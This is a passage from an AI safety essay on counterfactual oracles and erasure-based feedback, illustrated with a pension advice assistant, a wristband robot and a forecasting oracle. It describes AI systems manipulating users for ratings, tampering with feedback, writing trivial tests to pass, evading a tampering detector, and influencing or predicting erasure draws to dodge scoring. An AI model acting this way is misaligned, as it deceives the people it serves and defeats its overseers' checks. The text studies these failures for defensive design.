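Every customer has two possible verdicts: $V_0$, without the assistant's message, and $V_1$, after reading it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes human feedback on language models in similar terms. Each person has a potential verdict on every pair of responses that a model could have shown, but researchers only observe the verdict on the pair it did show. Likewise, nobody can observe both $V_0$ and $V_1$ for the same decision. A random draw gets round this problem for averages:

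$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid E) = \mathbb{E}(V_0 \mid E) = \mathbb{E}(V_0).$$

The first step holds because the recorded verdict after an erasure is $V_0$. The second holds because the draw has nothing to do with what the customer thinks. So the erased cases are a fair sample of what all customers would have decided unaided, including those who read the message. This also holds within any group the predictor can distinguish, such as customers under 40.

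The outcome has to reach the grader, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's medical example, so customers have to return the form. If 40 customers approve and 60 refuse, but the form comes back from all 40 and only 30 of the 60, approval appears to be 57% instead of 40%.

### What the designers have to choose

The provider has to decide whose verdict counts. It could ask the customer, the customer's family or a panel of pension experts, and they may disagree. If it asks a group, $\mathbb{E}(V \mid E)$ is the share of its members who would approve, and someone still has to decide how large a share is enough.

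The wording of the question also matters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers designed interfaces and training to change how people state their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Two of the methods made people's choices closely match whichever of two mathematical models the researchers had picked. A form can therefore shift people's verdicts even when the AI system has no part in it, and withholding the assistant's messages leaves that influence with whoever writes the form.

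If the verdict concerns a plan that the assistant wrote, the customer has to see the plan to judge it, but erasure can still hide the assistant's description of it. Someone else could describe each plan in a standard format, giving its costs and risks. The assistant would then influence the verdict only through the content of the plan.

The target also depends on when the customer gives the verdict. A customer who has held the new fund for a year knows more about it than one who has just read a leaflet, but a year gives the assistant's other outputs more time to reach that customer. The provider should set the date in advance, because an assistant that could choose it would pick a time when the verdict was easy to predict.

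The choice of scoring rule matters more for yes-or-no verdicts than for share prices. Under absolute error, the best prediction is 0 whenever the approval rate is below one half, so a planner could not distinguish a fund that 5% of people want from one that 45% want.

### Predicting verdicts and acting on them

A predictor of verdicts can work like the counterfactual oracle, with the reward $I_E\,S(V, o)$. But the provider also needs a planner to decide whether to move a customer's savings and what to tell them. The planner works mostly in read worlds, since customers normally see its messages.

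Let $v(a, m)$ be the probability that a customer approves of action $a$ after reading message $m$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for a withheld message. If designers reward the planner with the verdict people actually give, it solves

$$\max_{a,\,m}\; v(a, m).$$

If they reward it with the predicted verdict from erased cases, it solves

$$\max_a\; v(a, \varnothing).$$

A more persuasive message can earn a higher reward under the first objective but makes no difference under the second. With the second objective, the planner's target has to be the verdict the customer would have given if the message had been withheld, even when the customer has read it and given a different verdict. The counterfactual agent that Everitt and colleagues describe plans in the same way, with a default policy in place of the withheld message. Since the second objective gives no reason to prefer one message to another,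 designers need a separate standard for messages, such as accuracy.

Rewarding the planner with actual verdicts could teach it to manipulate the people who give them. Designers might still use actual verdicts because they arrive constantly and are free, while erased verdicts are scarce. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) lists similar reasons for companies to train language models on users' ratings, and tests the effect with simulated users. The models learned to manipulate these users to get good ratings. Some encouraged users' self-destructive tendencies, and others subtly steered users away from actions that would have led to bad ratings. Standard evaluations may miss this behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how often real people would be manipulated this way.

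An accurate predictor does not prevent this if the planner's reward still depends on actual verdicts. It may even make the problem worse, because the planner can use it to identify customers who would refuse unless persuaded.

### Forty per cent or ninety

Suppose the provider has 10,000 customers and an erasure rate of 1%. Without reading the assistant's pitch, 40% of customers would approve of the move and 60% would rather stay in their current fund. After reading it, 90% approve.

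Of the 100 customers whose messages the machine withholds, 40 approve, compared with 8,910 of the other 9,900. A naive learner pools all the verdicts and concludes from the 8,950 approvals that 89.5% of customers want the new fund, so it sends everyone the pitch and moves everyone's savings. An erasure-based learner uses only the 100 unread cases and estimates 40%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it leaves everyone's savings where they are.

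The erasure-based learner can do better if it knows more about each customer. Suppose 4,000 customers are under 40 and would approve 70% of the time, while the 6,000 older customers would approve 20% of the time. The learner then moves only the younger group. The last column shows the number of customers who end up in a fund they would not have chosen unaided.

| System | Estimated approval | What it does | Customers in the wrong fund |
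|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 89.5% | Persuades and moves everyone | 6,000 |
| Erasure-based predictor, planner rewarded by actual verdicts | 40% | Persuades and moves everyone | 6,000 |
| Erasure-based predictor and planner | 40% | Moves nobody | 4,000 |
| The same, with customers' ages | 70% and 20% | Moves the younger customers | 2,400 |

One objection is that the pitch may have contained useful information. If the new fund charges half as much and customers had not realised this, the 90% who approve may be better informed than the 40%. Erasure removes good arguments along with manipulative ones. The provider can put the fees in the leaflet, so that people learn about them even when the pitch is erased unread. If approval in those cases rises to 75%, the fees explain 35 of the 50 percentage points and the rest of the pitch explains 15. The erasure-based planner would now move everyone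 if it knew nothing else about them. The design therefore shifts a good deal of power from the assistant to whoever writes the leaflet. If the provider chooses that person carefully, they will at least have no reward that depends on the verdict.

The gap between read and unread verdicts can also be used to measure influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. Where researchers cannot observe preferences directly, it suggests comparing the choices people make in a fixed situation. A limit of 10 percentage points would rule out the pension pitch. But a planner rewarded by actual verdicts would still have a reason to shift preferences as far as the limit allows, and the erasure-based target removes that reason.

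### Asking a person once in 100,000 decisions

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, applies a similar idea to systems that make too many decisions for people to review, such as those that trade assets or operate heavy machinery. In the usual arrangements, a person tells the system what to do or watches it and can step in. Christiano proposes that the system should do what it expects a person would have told it to do if asked. The steps are:

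1. Before each decision, the system flips a coin that lands heads with a very small probability, for instance 0.001%.
2. If it lands heads, the system sends the case to a person with the relevant context. The reply can come long after the decision.
3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say after heads, and acts as if they had said it.

If the system cannot foresee the coin, it only has to predict what this person will say given heads, which is again $\mathbb{E}(V \mid E)$, with heads as the event. A system that makes a million decisions a day would send about ten of them to a reviewer, who could spend an hour on a decision the system made in a second. The reviewer could also be a group, and Christiano even suggests a democracy. In his grant summary for the Future of Life Institute, *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, he explains that direct human control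 of every decision becomes more limiting and expensive as AI systems grow more capable.

Christiano gives two reasons to keep consulting people. Reviewers need practice, although one person can get it by handling a few cases a day from thousands of machines. The predictor also needs data, but a capable one could manage with little, just as someone who hears "be careful with those boxes" can infer, without having seen any boxes dropped, that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weak predictor would have to consult people regularly, perhaps sharing the replies among many systems. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that random selection also keeps the reviewed cases representative of the rest.

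With a good predictor, the system fails only where the prediction is wrong or where a real reviewer would have made the same mistake. A weak predictor makes more errors, but they come from poor judgement rather than different goals. To test whether a predictor is good enough, Christiano suggests recording the circumstances of a decision, having people deliberate about it at length, and comparing how well the AI and a person deciding on the spot predict their conclusion. He acknowledges that a system able to cut people out of the process must also have no reason to do so, and that the predictor is one more part that can fail.

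This design handles the planner correctly, because the system acts on predicted replies even when a real reply is on its way. But in the second step the system supplies the context, so it could influence the target by presenting the case in a way that makes the reply easier to predict or more favourable. The reviewer may also have seen the decision's results before answering. To make heads a true erasure event, a fixed procedure would have to compile the file and leave out both the system's recommendation and the decision's results.

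### A robot that hands out wristbands

Random checks alone do not stop a system from manipulating approval. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a robot working at a concert where half of the visitors are old enough to drink. A visitor looks the right age two times out of three. At the entrance, the robot can give the visitor a wristband that marks them as an adult, refuse one, or check their ID. If it does not check, there is a 1% chance that human staff will check afterwards, correct any mistake and penalise the robot. The robot later serves drinks at the bar.

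At the entrance, the robot loses one point for each penalty and one for each ID check, because checks annoy visitors. At the bar, it gains one point for serving a visitor with a wristband and loses one for serving a visitor without one. Each set of rewards works well on its own. The first leads the robot to give wristbands to visitors who look old enough, and the second leads it to serve only visitors who have them. But if the robot maximizes the sum of the two, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks.

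If it judges honestly by appearance, half of the visitors end up with wristbands, and staff catch a mistake with probability $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac1{100}$. Its expected reward per visitor is

$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac1{300} = \tfrac{149}{300}.$$

If it gives everyone a wristband, staff catch one visitor in 200. That visitor costs it a point and buys nothing, while each of the others earns it a point:

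$$\tfrac{199}{200} - \tfrac1{200} = \tfrac{99}{100}.$$

More checks would make honesty the better strategy only if staff checked more than three quarters of the visitors. If they check a share $c$, honesty earns $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{c}{3}$ and giving everyone a wristband earns $1 - c$. Like a customer's approval of the new fund, the wristband permits a later action that earns a reward, and the system that collects the reward also controls who has permission.

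For the first repair, a policy counterfactual, Armstrong and O'Rourke replace "the visitor has a wristband" in the bar reward with "the visitor would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". Checking everyone would be a poor way to run the entrance, since each check loses the robot a point, but the robot never has to follow this default policy. The new condition is true of exactly those visitors who are old enough, whatever the robot does, so giving a wristband to someone underage no longer earns any reward at the bar. The robot gives wristbands to visitors who look old enough and serves those it believes to be adults.

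The drawback is that real wristbands no longer control the robot. If a manager removes someone's wristband, the robot at most learns something about that person's age. The second repair, a causal counterfactual, restores this control. The robot gains a point for serving a visitor staff have checked and found to be an adult, loses a point for serving one they found to be too young, and gets nothing at the bar for anyone else. It usually cannot tell whom the staff have checked, so it has to treat each visitor as someone they may have checked. If the robot gives a wristband to someone who looks old enough and sees no correction, it assigns a probability of $\tfrac{2}{299}$ to staff having confirmed that the person is an adult. Serving this person is then worth only $\tfrac{2}{299}$ of a point, which is still more than the zero it gets for refusing.

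Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate the first row of the table below, and the other two follow from the same probabilities.

| Reward at the bar depends on | Honest wristbands | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the visitor has a wristband | 0.497 | 0.990 |
| Whether the visitor would have one if the robot always checked ID | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| What staff found, for checked visitors only | 0.0017 | 0 |

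Both repairs make honesty the better policy, but the margins are small, and a learning system might need many visitors to detect them. The staff checks in the last row work like erasure events, because a person settles the question independently and only those cases count. However, an ID card records a fact that existed before anyone asked, while a customer may have no settled view of a pension fund until someone presents the question. A verdict collected in an erasure event may therefore partly create the view it is meant to measure.

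### Asking about a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes another way to separate a system's behaviour from the feedback it learns from. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and learns only from a supervisor's rating of the other. The paper compares this to counterfactual oracles, which likewise do not learn from outputs that a supervisor has seen.

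Suppose that carrying out $a$ corrupts the feedback by an amount $c$, which is the same whatever $k$ the agent asks about. Let $\delta(k)$ be the supervisor's true rating and $\pi(k)$ the probability that the agent picks $k$. A standard learning rule changes the policy in proportion to the rating times $\nabla \log \pi(k)$, the direction that makes $k$ more likely. On average, the change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big].$$

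The two expectations in the last term separate because the agent drew $a$ and $k$ independently. The final factor is zero because probabilities sum to one. So the corruption does not change what the agent learns on average.

The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agents' feedback, which they can corrupt by pushing the blocks. An ordinary reinforcement learner did so in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. Adding a detector that penalised tampering did not help, because the agent learned to evade it. An agent that learned from ratings of its own actions tampered in 18% of episodes, and the decoupled version in 6%. An agent with feedback that could not be corrupted also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent's tampering was probably accidental.

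Persuasion, however, breaks the proof's assumption. A pitch for the new fund raises the customer's approval of moving and lowers their approval of staying, so the corruption depends on which option the question is about. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings self-aggrandizing, and suspect that the method may still work as long as the agent rarely chooses them. Erasure does not need the assumption, because the customer never sees the pitch.

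### Leaving people's opinions out of the calculation

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, begin with parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. They call these delicate. Their agent scores an action $a$ by the reward it would bring if the delicate part $Z$ had developed as it would have under a default action $\bar a$:

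$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

For the pension assistant, $Z$ is the customer's opinion of the fund. Lower fees count in favour of moving, but a change of opinion caused by the pitch does not.

In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. Pushing the person into a river opens the path and gives a reward of 10, while the long way round gives 1. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. The agent can respond to changes in the delicate part of the world, but has no incentive to cause them.

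The framework covers decoupled approval and the uninfluenceable learning processes described earlier as special cases. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally cannot identify the effects the agent needs to calculate, so designers must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Real erasures avoid this problem because a verdict after one withheld message is a single step, which people can observe directly.

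A pension planner that gains nothing from changing people's preferences can still change them by accident. In a simulated recommender system with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, the path-specific methods slowed the drift in users' preferences without making recommendations noticeably less accurate. Preferences still drifted because the simulation assumed that users grow fonder of whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them.

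### Applications to language models

Researchers have applied parts of this approach to language models, although the models in the studies described here do not learn from human verdicts in randomly erased cases. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to maximize an overseer's rating of its current step. The overseer judges how useful the step will be later, without using what actually happens afterwards. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate tests that it had not written.

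MONA removes a model's incentive to act now in ways that raise its later ratings. The model can still make a single step look better than it is, because the overseer reads that step before rating it. MONA therefore cannot prevent sycophancy, the tendency to say what users want to hear. Erasure addresses this problem as long as the overseer can judge the step from a description the model did not write.

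*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) uses a counterfactual to protect a model's answers from user pressure. The researchers give a model evidence about a hidden fact and have the user disagree with its answer. The prompt states how reliable the user is, so the same disagreement can be evidence or just pressure. Under pressure, a 7-billion-parameter model changed its answer 77% of the time. The researchers then ran it again on a prompt with the pressure removed and the evidence kept, and copied the internal activity associated with the answer into the first run. In 300 test cases, the model resisted pressure and updated on evidence every time. A version of the method that needs only one run resisted pressure 73% of the time and updated on evidence 97% of the time. Training a model only to resist pressure reduced its rate of updating on evidence to 1%.

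A pension provider wants the reverse, to protect customers' verdicts from the model, but it can use the same two measurements. A good value target should stay the same when the assistant adds flattery and change when the assistant reports lower fees. The provider would also face the difficulty Yang and Yeung describe in writing a prompt without pressure. Pressure is easy to remove when it is in its own sentence, but much harder when the same sentence both informs and persuades, as "most people your age have already switched" does.

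## Keeping the system from changing the chance of erasure

The derivation for the counterfactual oracle treated the erasure rate as a constant, which scales the reward without changing which answer is best. If the answer can affect the rate, the expected reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}(R \mid o) = P(E \mid o)\,\mathbb{E}\big(S(F, o) \mid E, o\big),$$

and the system can raise it through either factor. It may then give up some accuracy in return for a more favourable chance of erasure.

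### Trading accuracy for a different rate

One entrant in Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) proposed asking an oracle how an assembly of randomly chosen citizens, such as the 99 who considered abortion in Ireland, would vote on a law. Suppose the oracle predicts the number of votes in favour, and its score is minus the squared error. If the best forecast is 60 votes and the result has a standard deviation of 2 votes, the honest answer has an expected score of −4. With an erasure rate of 1%, this averages $0.01 \times (-4) = -0.04$ per episode.

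A forecast that is about 1.4 votes off has an expected score of −6 if an erasure occurs. If something about the forecast halves the erasure rate to 0.005, its overall expected score is $0.005 \times (-6) = -0.03$, which is better than an honest forecast's. This oracle loses points only when an erasure occurs, so it scores better when people read its answers.

Adding 10 to every score gives the system an incentive to raise the chance of erasure instead of lowering it. The honest forecast has an expected score of 6 and, at a 1% erasure rate, earns 0.06 on average. The worse forecast has an expected score of 4, but if it doubles the erasure rate to 2%, it earns 0.08.

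Two scoring rules that lead to the same answer when the erasure rate is fixed can therefore lead to very different answers when the oracle can influence that rate. The rule $2oF - o^2$ equals minus the squared error plus $F^2$, a term that is harmless when the rate is fixed. In the assembly example, this term raises the best expected score from −4 to 3,600, so an oracle scored by $2oF - o^2$ would move its forecast by up to 42 votes to double the erasure rate.

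With minus the squared error, a forecast that misses the best one by $d$ votes and multiplies the rate by $k$ beats the honest forecast if

$$k\,(4 + d^2) < 4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad d^2 < 4\left(\tfrac{1}{k} - 1\right).$$

A forecast that halves the erasure rate can be off by up to 2 votes and still score at least as well as the honest forecast. One that cuts the rate to a tenth can be off by up to 6. A forecast that prevents erasure altogether scores zero, so it beats the honest one no matter how large its error is.

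A weak influence on the erasure rate does little damage. If each vote of error lowers the rate by 5% of its value, the best forecast is only 0.1 votes off. The damage grows when many answers share a draw, as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) allows. With 100 such forecasts in one episode, the honest total is −400, and halving the rate would offset an error of up to 20 votes in a single forecast, so the oracle could give one bad answer to influence the draw for all of them.

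### How an answer can affect the draw

The system can most directly change the chance of erasure by influencing the people who choose which answers to withhold. If the assembly's staff read each forecast before deciding, they may be reluctant to withhold an alarming one but happy to withhold a dull one, so a forecast's wording can change the rate of erasure even when the staff are careful and honest.

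A random number generator can create the same problem. Some programs seed their generator with the current time. If a program does this when the answer arrives, the oracle can change the draw by answering a moment later.

Asking an oracle repeatedly changes the number of chances for an erasure. In another entry in *Contest*, a campaign team asks an oracle to predict a debate, prepares its candidate with the prediction, and asks again until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure occurs. If each round has a 1% chance of erasure, the chance of at least one erasure in ten rounds is 9.6%. An oracle that maximizes only its score for the current round gains nothing by changing the number of rounds. But if a single score based on squared error covers all the rounds, the oracle gains by predicting a win so that the team stops asking.

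People may also repeat a question because they got no answer. If they do, the question stays unanswered only when both draws hide the answer, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Armstrong therefore requires people to wait until the outcome is known before asking again.

An urgent answer may lead people to break the protocol. Suppose a withheld forecast warns that the vote will cause riots, and an employee who monitors withheld messages releases half of those with such warnings. Adding a warning then halves the erasure rate, as in the example above.

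The operators could base the score on the draw instead of on whether the answer stayed hidden. The rate would then stay at 1%, but people would have read half of the scored forecasts that contain warnings, so the system could again raise its score by manipulating readers. The answers therefore have to stay sealed until the episode ends, and an organisation with a duty to pass on warnings needs another source for them.

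### Guessing the draw

A system that cannot change the draw may still be able to guess it. Let $q$ be the probability, given the system's evidence, that the current answer will go unread. The system's expected reward is $q\,\mathbb{E}(S(F, o) \mid E)$, so the honest answer is still best as long as $q$ is above zero.

The system's incentive to be honest weakens as $q$ falls. Improving the expected score from −6 to −4 is worth 0.02 points when $q$ is 1%, but only 0.000002 when it is one in a million. When $q$ is zero, something other than the score determines what the system writes, such as a saving in computation or a habit from earlier training.

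Operators could not tell from the scores whether a system was predicting which forecasts would be erased, because only erased forecasts are scored. If 100 out of 10,000 forecasts were erased, a system that always predicted this correctly could answer those 100 accurately and put anything in the 9,900 that people read. Operators can look for the problem by including questions whose outcomes do not depend on readers, such as next month's rainfall. If the system is less accurate on the published answers to these questions than on the erased ones, it is probably predicting which answers will be erased.

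Clues about whether an answer will be erased might come from a predictable random number generator, a log file, or a grading program that starts only after an erasure. The question itself can also be a clue. If operators never withhold answers about emergencies, a system can infer that those answers won't be scored. The erasure rate may vary between questions, but it must be above zero for every kind of question whose answers people want to rely on. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can now detect when someone is evaluating them, which is a closely related ability.

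### Repairing the incentive

The table gives the expected reward per episode for the honest forecast and for three versions of a worse forecast with an expected score of −6. The first version halves the erasure rate, the second doubles it, and the third prevents erasure, except where a sealed draw stops them.

| Design | Honest forecast | Halves the rate | Doubles the rate | Prevents erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
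| Minus squared error | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Minus squared error, plus 10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Minus squared error with a sealed draw | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Minus squared error, divided by the true rate | −4 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Minus squared error, plus 4 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Read answers earn their expected score | −4 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A sealed draw makes $P(E \mid o)$ the same for every answer. One way to do this is to record a random number from 0 to 99 before anyone asks the question, and keep it secret. After the oracle has committed to an answer, a physical device generates a second number in the same range. A machine adds the two numbers and hides the answer if the sum is 0 or 100. If the first number is uniformly random and secret, the oracle can't change the chance of erasure by influencing the device, because the chance is 1% whatever the second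 number is. The secrecy also prevents the oracle from predicting whether its answer will be hidden. The arrangement assumes that nobody can override the machine.

Dividing the score by the erasure probability is meant to cancel the leak:

$$\mathbb{E}\left(\frac{I_E\,S(F, o)}{P(E \mid o)} \,\middle|\, o\right) = \mathbb{E}\big(S(F, o) \mid E, o\big).$$

Dividing by the official rate of 1% would achieve nothing, since that is a constant. The grader needs the true rate for this particular answer, including the effect of its wording on the staff. If a forecast halves the rate, the honest forecast still earns more only if the grader estimates the new rate at below 0.75%. At an estimate of 0.8%, the worse forecast earns −3.75, which beats the honest forecast's −4. If a forecast prevents erasure completely, the grader never scores it, and its reward of zero also beats −4. Adding 10 to the score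 before dividing solves this last problem, because the honest forecast then earns 6.

Even an exact estimate of the overall rate does not stop an oracle from influencing *when* erasures occur. Suppose the campaign before the vote is equally likely to be quiet or stormy, and the variance of the result is 1 after a quiet campaign and 7 after a stormy one. The average variance is still 4. If a forecast's wording makes staff unwilling to withhold it in a stormy campaign, the grader scores it only in quiet ones. The forecast can then be up to 1.7 votes off and still have an expected score above −4. In the extreme case, a forecast that stays hidden only when it is about to come true gets a perfect score.

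Shifting the scores works differently. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if an agent cannot influence an event, and gets a constant reward $c$ whenever it happens, the agent behaves as if the event were impossible. The size of $c$ makes no difference. The counterfactual oracle is an example, with $c = 0$ and people reading the answer as the event. Once the oracle can influence the draw, though, its expected reward is

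$$c + P(E \mid o)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big(S(F, o) \mid E, o\big) - c\Big),$$

and the value of $c$ matters. If $c$ equals the best expected score, the bracket is zero for the honest answer and negative for any worse one. Paying −4 for each read forecast would do this, and adding 4 to the erased scores has the same effect on incentives.

The honest forecast then ties with any forecast that prevents erasure, since both earn zero. Adding 4.1 instead of 4 makes the honest forecast earn more. It also creates a slight incentive to increase the erasure rate, but a forecast that doubled the rate would earn more than the honest one only if the two differed by less than about 0.2 votes.

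To set the shift, designers have to know how predictable each vote is before it happens. If they are off by half a point, leaving the honest forecast with an expected score of −0.5, the oracle would accept an error of up to 0.7 votes to halve the chance of erasure. This is still much less than the 2 votes it would accept without any shift. The entrant who proposed the assembly question gave a perfect prediction a score of zero and subtracted a penalty for each wrong vote. Under that rule, an oracle that expects to get some votes wrong still has an incentive to make erasure less likely, because it prefers not to have its answer scored.

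Another fix comes from research on indifference, which tries to make agents neutral about events they could influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an agent that gets extra reward when it switches from one reward function to another. The extra reward equals what the agent could have expected under the old function minus what it expects under the new one. In their example of a concert robot, this cancels what the robot would gain at the bar from handing out extra wristbands, so it gives them only to visitors who look old enough.

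For an oracle, the equivalent is to pay each read answer the score that it would have expected after an erasure:

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o) + (1 - I_E)\,\hat S(o).$$

If the estimate $\hat S(o)$ is exact, the expected reward is the same at every erasure rate, so the system gains nothing by preventing erasure. But 99% of the rewards now come from the estimate. If a forecast with a true expected score of −6 is estimated at −3.9, its expected reward is about −3.92, which is higher than the honest forecast's. The system then has a strong reason to fool whatever produces the estimate. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that their compensating rewards are unstable, because an agent would not expect to lose anything by deleting them.

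The sealed draw is the best foundation because it removes the system's influence. The other repairs try to offset that influence, which requires a number that nobody can measure exactly. A shift is still worth adding as a precaution, because even a rough one reduces the system's gain from any remaining leak.

### How rare erasures can be

In *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, Armstrong (2015) proposes a general rule for defining what would have happened. Designers pick a random event $X$ that the AI cannot manipulate, make the thing they care about depend on it, and define the counterfactual by the result of $X$. His suggestions for $X$ include a well-defined chaotic process and the recorded but still-unrevealed result of a past process.

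Armstrong applies the rule to an AI whose goal changes when people press a button. He would have the goal change only if somebody presses the button and $X = 1$, so the counterfactual is $X = 0$. The more obvious counterfactual, that nobody presses the button, depends on people whom the AI can influence. An oracle's target should likewise depend on the sealed number, not on whether people read the answer.

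Armstrong suggests making $X = 1$ almost certain, so that the button nearly always works. For an oracle, this would mean a tiny erasure rate, so very few answers would be lost. Such a rate leaves little training data, and it also causes two problems that Paul Christiano raises in a reply to the post.

Conditioning on a very improbable event can lead to strange beliefs. Suppose an oracle thinks there is one chance in a million that it is in an artificial test where half of all answers go unread. Since it scores only in unread worlds, what matters is the probability of the test given an erasure. By Bayes' rule, this is

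$$\frac{10^{-6} \times \tfrac12}{10^{-6} \times \tfrac12 + (1 - 10^{-6})\,\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the erasure rate outside the test. At a rate of 1%, the probability is 0.005%. At one in a million it is about a third, and at one in a billion it is 99.8%. The oracle would then be predicting what the test's designers would record, not how the assembly would vote. To keep the probability below 1%, the erasure rate has to be at least about one in 20,000.

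The exact limit depends on how much probability the oracle assigns to such ideas, which its designers may not know. Christiano warns that trying to remove these ideas by giving the AI a very confident model of the world can also have strange results.

One contest entrant proposed comparing an oracle's answer with the answer of a person who can ask the oracle subquestions. To remove the incentive to manipulate this person, the entrant considered scoring only the cases in which the draws hide every answer. At 1% per answer, a question with two subquestions would be scored one time in a million. The entrant suggested either scaling up the reward or raising the erasure rate for subquestions. Raising the rate is the better choice, because a larger reward restores the incentive to be accurate but does not change the strange beliefs.

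Christiano also worries about how people behave when something extremely unlikely happens. He discusses a button that sets off explosives with a probability of 99.9999%, and an AI that plans for the case where they don't go off. People who press such a button and see nothing happen would probably panic and turn off the machine anyway. Similarly, if a forecasting service shows a blank screen one time in a million, its staff may suspect an attack and postpone the vote. The oracle would then give an accurate forecast of a vote held during a security scare. This would also affect Heitzig's interval answers, which start from people's reaction to getting no answer.

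This problem depends on how often people encounter erasures, while the strange beliefs depend on the erasure rate per answer. Christiano's scheme for reviewing AI decisions has a rate of only 0.001%, but reviewers who get cases every day would find those cases routine. With the numbers above, the oracle would still give the artificial test a probability of about 5%.

People react less if they don't know that an erasure has occurred. One contest entry describes an oracle that chooses a message and when to deliver it. The oracle might, for instance, warn people to stop a research programme once it becomes dangerous. Silence is normal until the warning arrives, and nobody learns of an erasure until the episode ends. This does not work when people expect an immediate answer.

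Commenters on the contest also suggested insurance that pays out after an erasure, to compensate clients for the lost answer. At a fair price, a £1 premium buys £100 of cover if the erasure rate is 1%, and £1 million if it is one in a million. Large payouts would make clients much richer when the answer is erased than when it is read, and the oracle would predict what these richer clients do. The cover should therefore be no larger than the loss.

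Some designs don't use a real random draw to decide whether erasure happens. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle whose erasures happen only in its planning world, so there is no real draw for it to influence or guess. Erasure can also be certain in that world, which removes the need to condition on a rare event.

Bengio and colleagues' ban on learning from the consequences of published predictions is quite strict. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of the predictor by checking which one's published forecasts turned out better, though they may add later observations to the data for a future training run. The predictor's training reward therefore does not depend on whether anyone reads an answer. But to predict what people would decide without its help, the predictor still needs evidence of how they behave without it, and records of past erasures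 would be a good source.

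## Limiting what the system gains by acting in unread worlds

Erasure stops an oracle from using its answer to change the outcome, but the oracle would still score higher if it could control the outcome by other means. In the assembly example, the best forecast of the vote has an expected score of −4. If the oracle could fix the result at 60, its score after an erasure would rise to 0. At an erasure rate of 1%, controlling the vote would raise its expected score by 0.04 points per episode. A sealed draw does not reduce this gain, so designers also have to limit what the system can do in unread worlds and how much it can gain there.

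### An incentive without the means

A causal influence diagram has a node for each decision a system makes, each reward it receives and each relevant fact about the world, with arrows from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* defines a system as having an intervention incentive on a node if it could achieve a higher expected reward by also controlling that node. The incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows leads from the node to a reward.

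The diagrams for a counterfactual oracle differ between the two worlds:

| System | Can the answer change the world? | Does the state of the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question-answering system | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, read world | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, unread world | No | Yes |

The oracle has an incentive to influence the world only when its answer cannot do so. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the actual world and the counterfactual one in a single diagram. The answer affects the actual world, but the reward depends on the counterfactual one, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. It still has an incentive to influence the counterfactual world, and the design is safe only because no arrow leads from anything the system does to that world.

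A missing arrow in a diagram is an assumption that can be wrong. *Understanding Agent Incentives* gives the example of a Super Mario game that will run arbitrary code if the player makes the right sequence of moves. A diagram of the game as its designers intended would have no arrow from the moves to the program.

### Other ways to act

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nobody can manipulate the automated grader, the only thing that still reads an erased answer. If the answer is a number, the grader just subtracts and squares, so there is little to attack, but text is riskier. One entrant in *Contest* proposed asking an oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum and using a machine-learning model to measure how closely the predicted posts resemble the real ones. The entrant warned that the oracle might write text that attacks this model, and suggested a simpler similarity measure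 as a fallback.

The stored answer is another weak point. After an erasure, three months pass before the grader learns the share price. If the oracle is still running then, it could replace its stored answer with the correct one or alter the price feed. Designers can prevent this by always shutting the oracle down as soon as it has answered and keeping the answer on a medium that nobody can rewrite. The grader can calculate the score later without the oracle.

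Before it answers, the oracle may also be able to affect its computer and, through it, any connected network. These actions come before the draw, so they affect both read and unread worlds.

A system that does more than answer questions is harder to contain. An erasure hides the pension assistant's message, but the assistant might also fill in forms or start transferring a customer's savings. If the customer notices the transfer, the assistant has still influenced their decision. In erased cases, all of the assistant's actions towards that customer, not only its messages, therefore have to stop or follow a fixed default.

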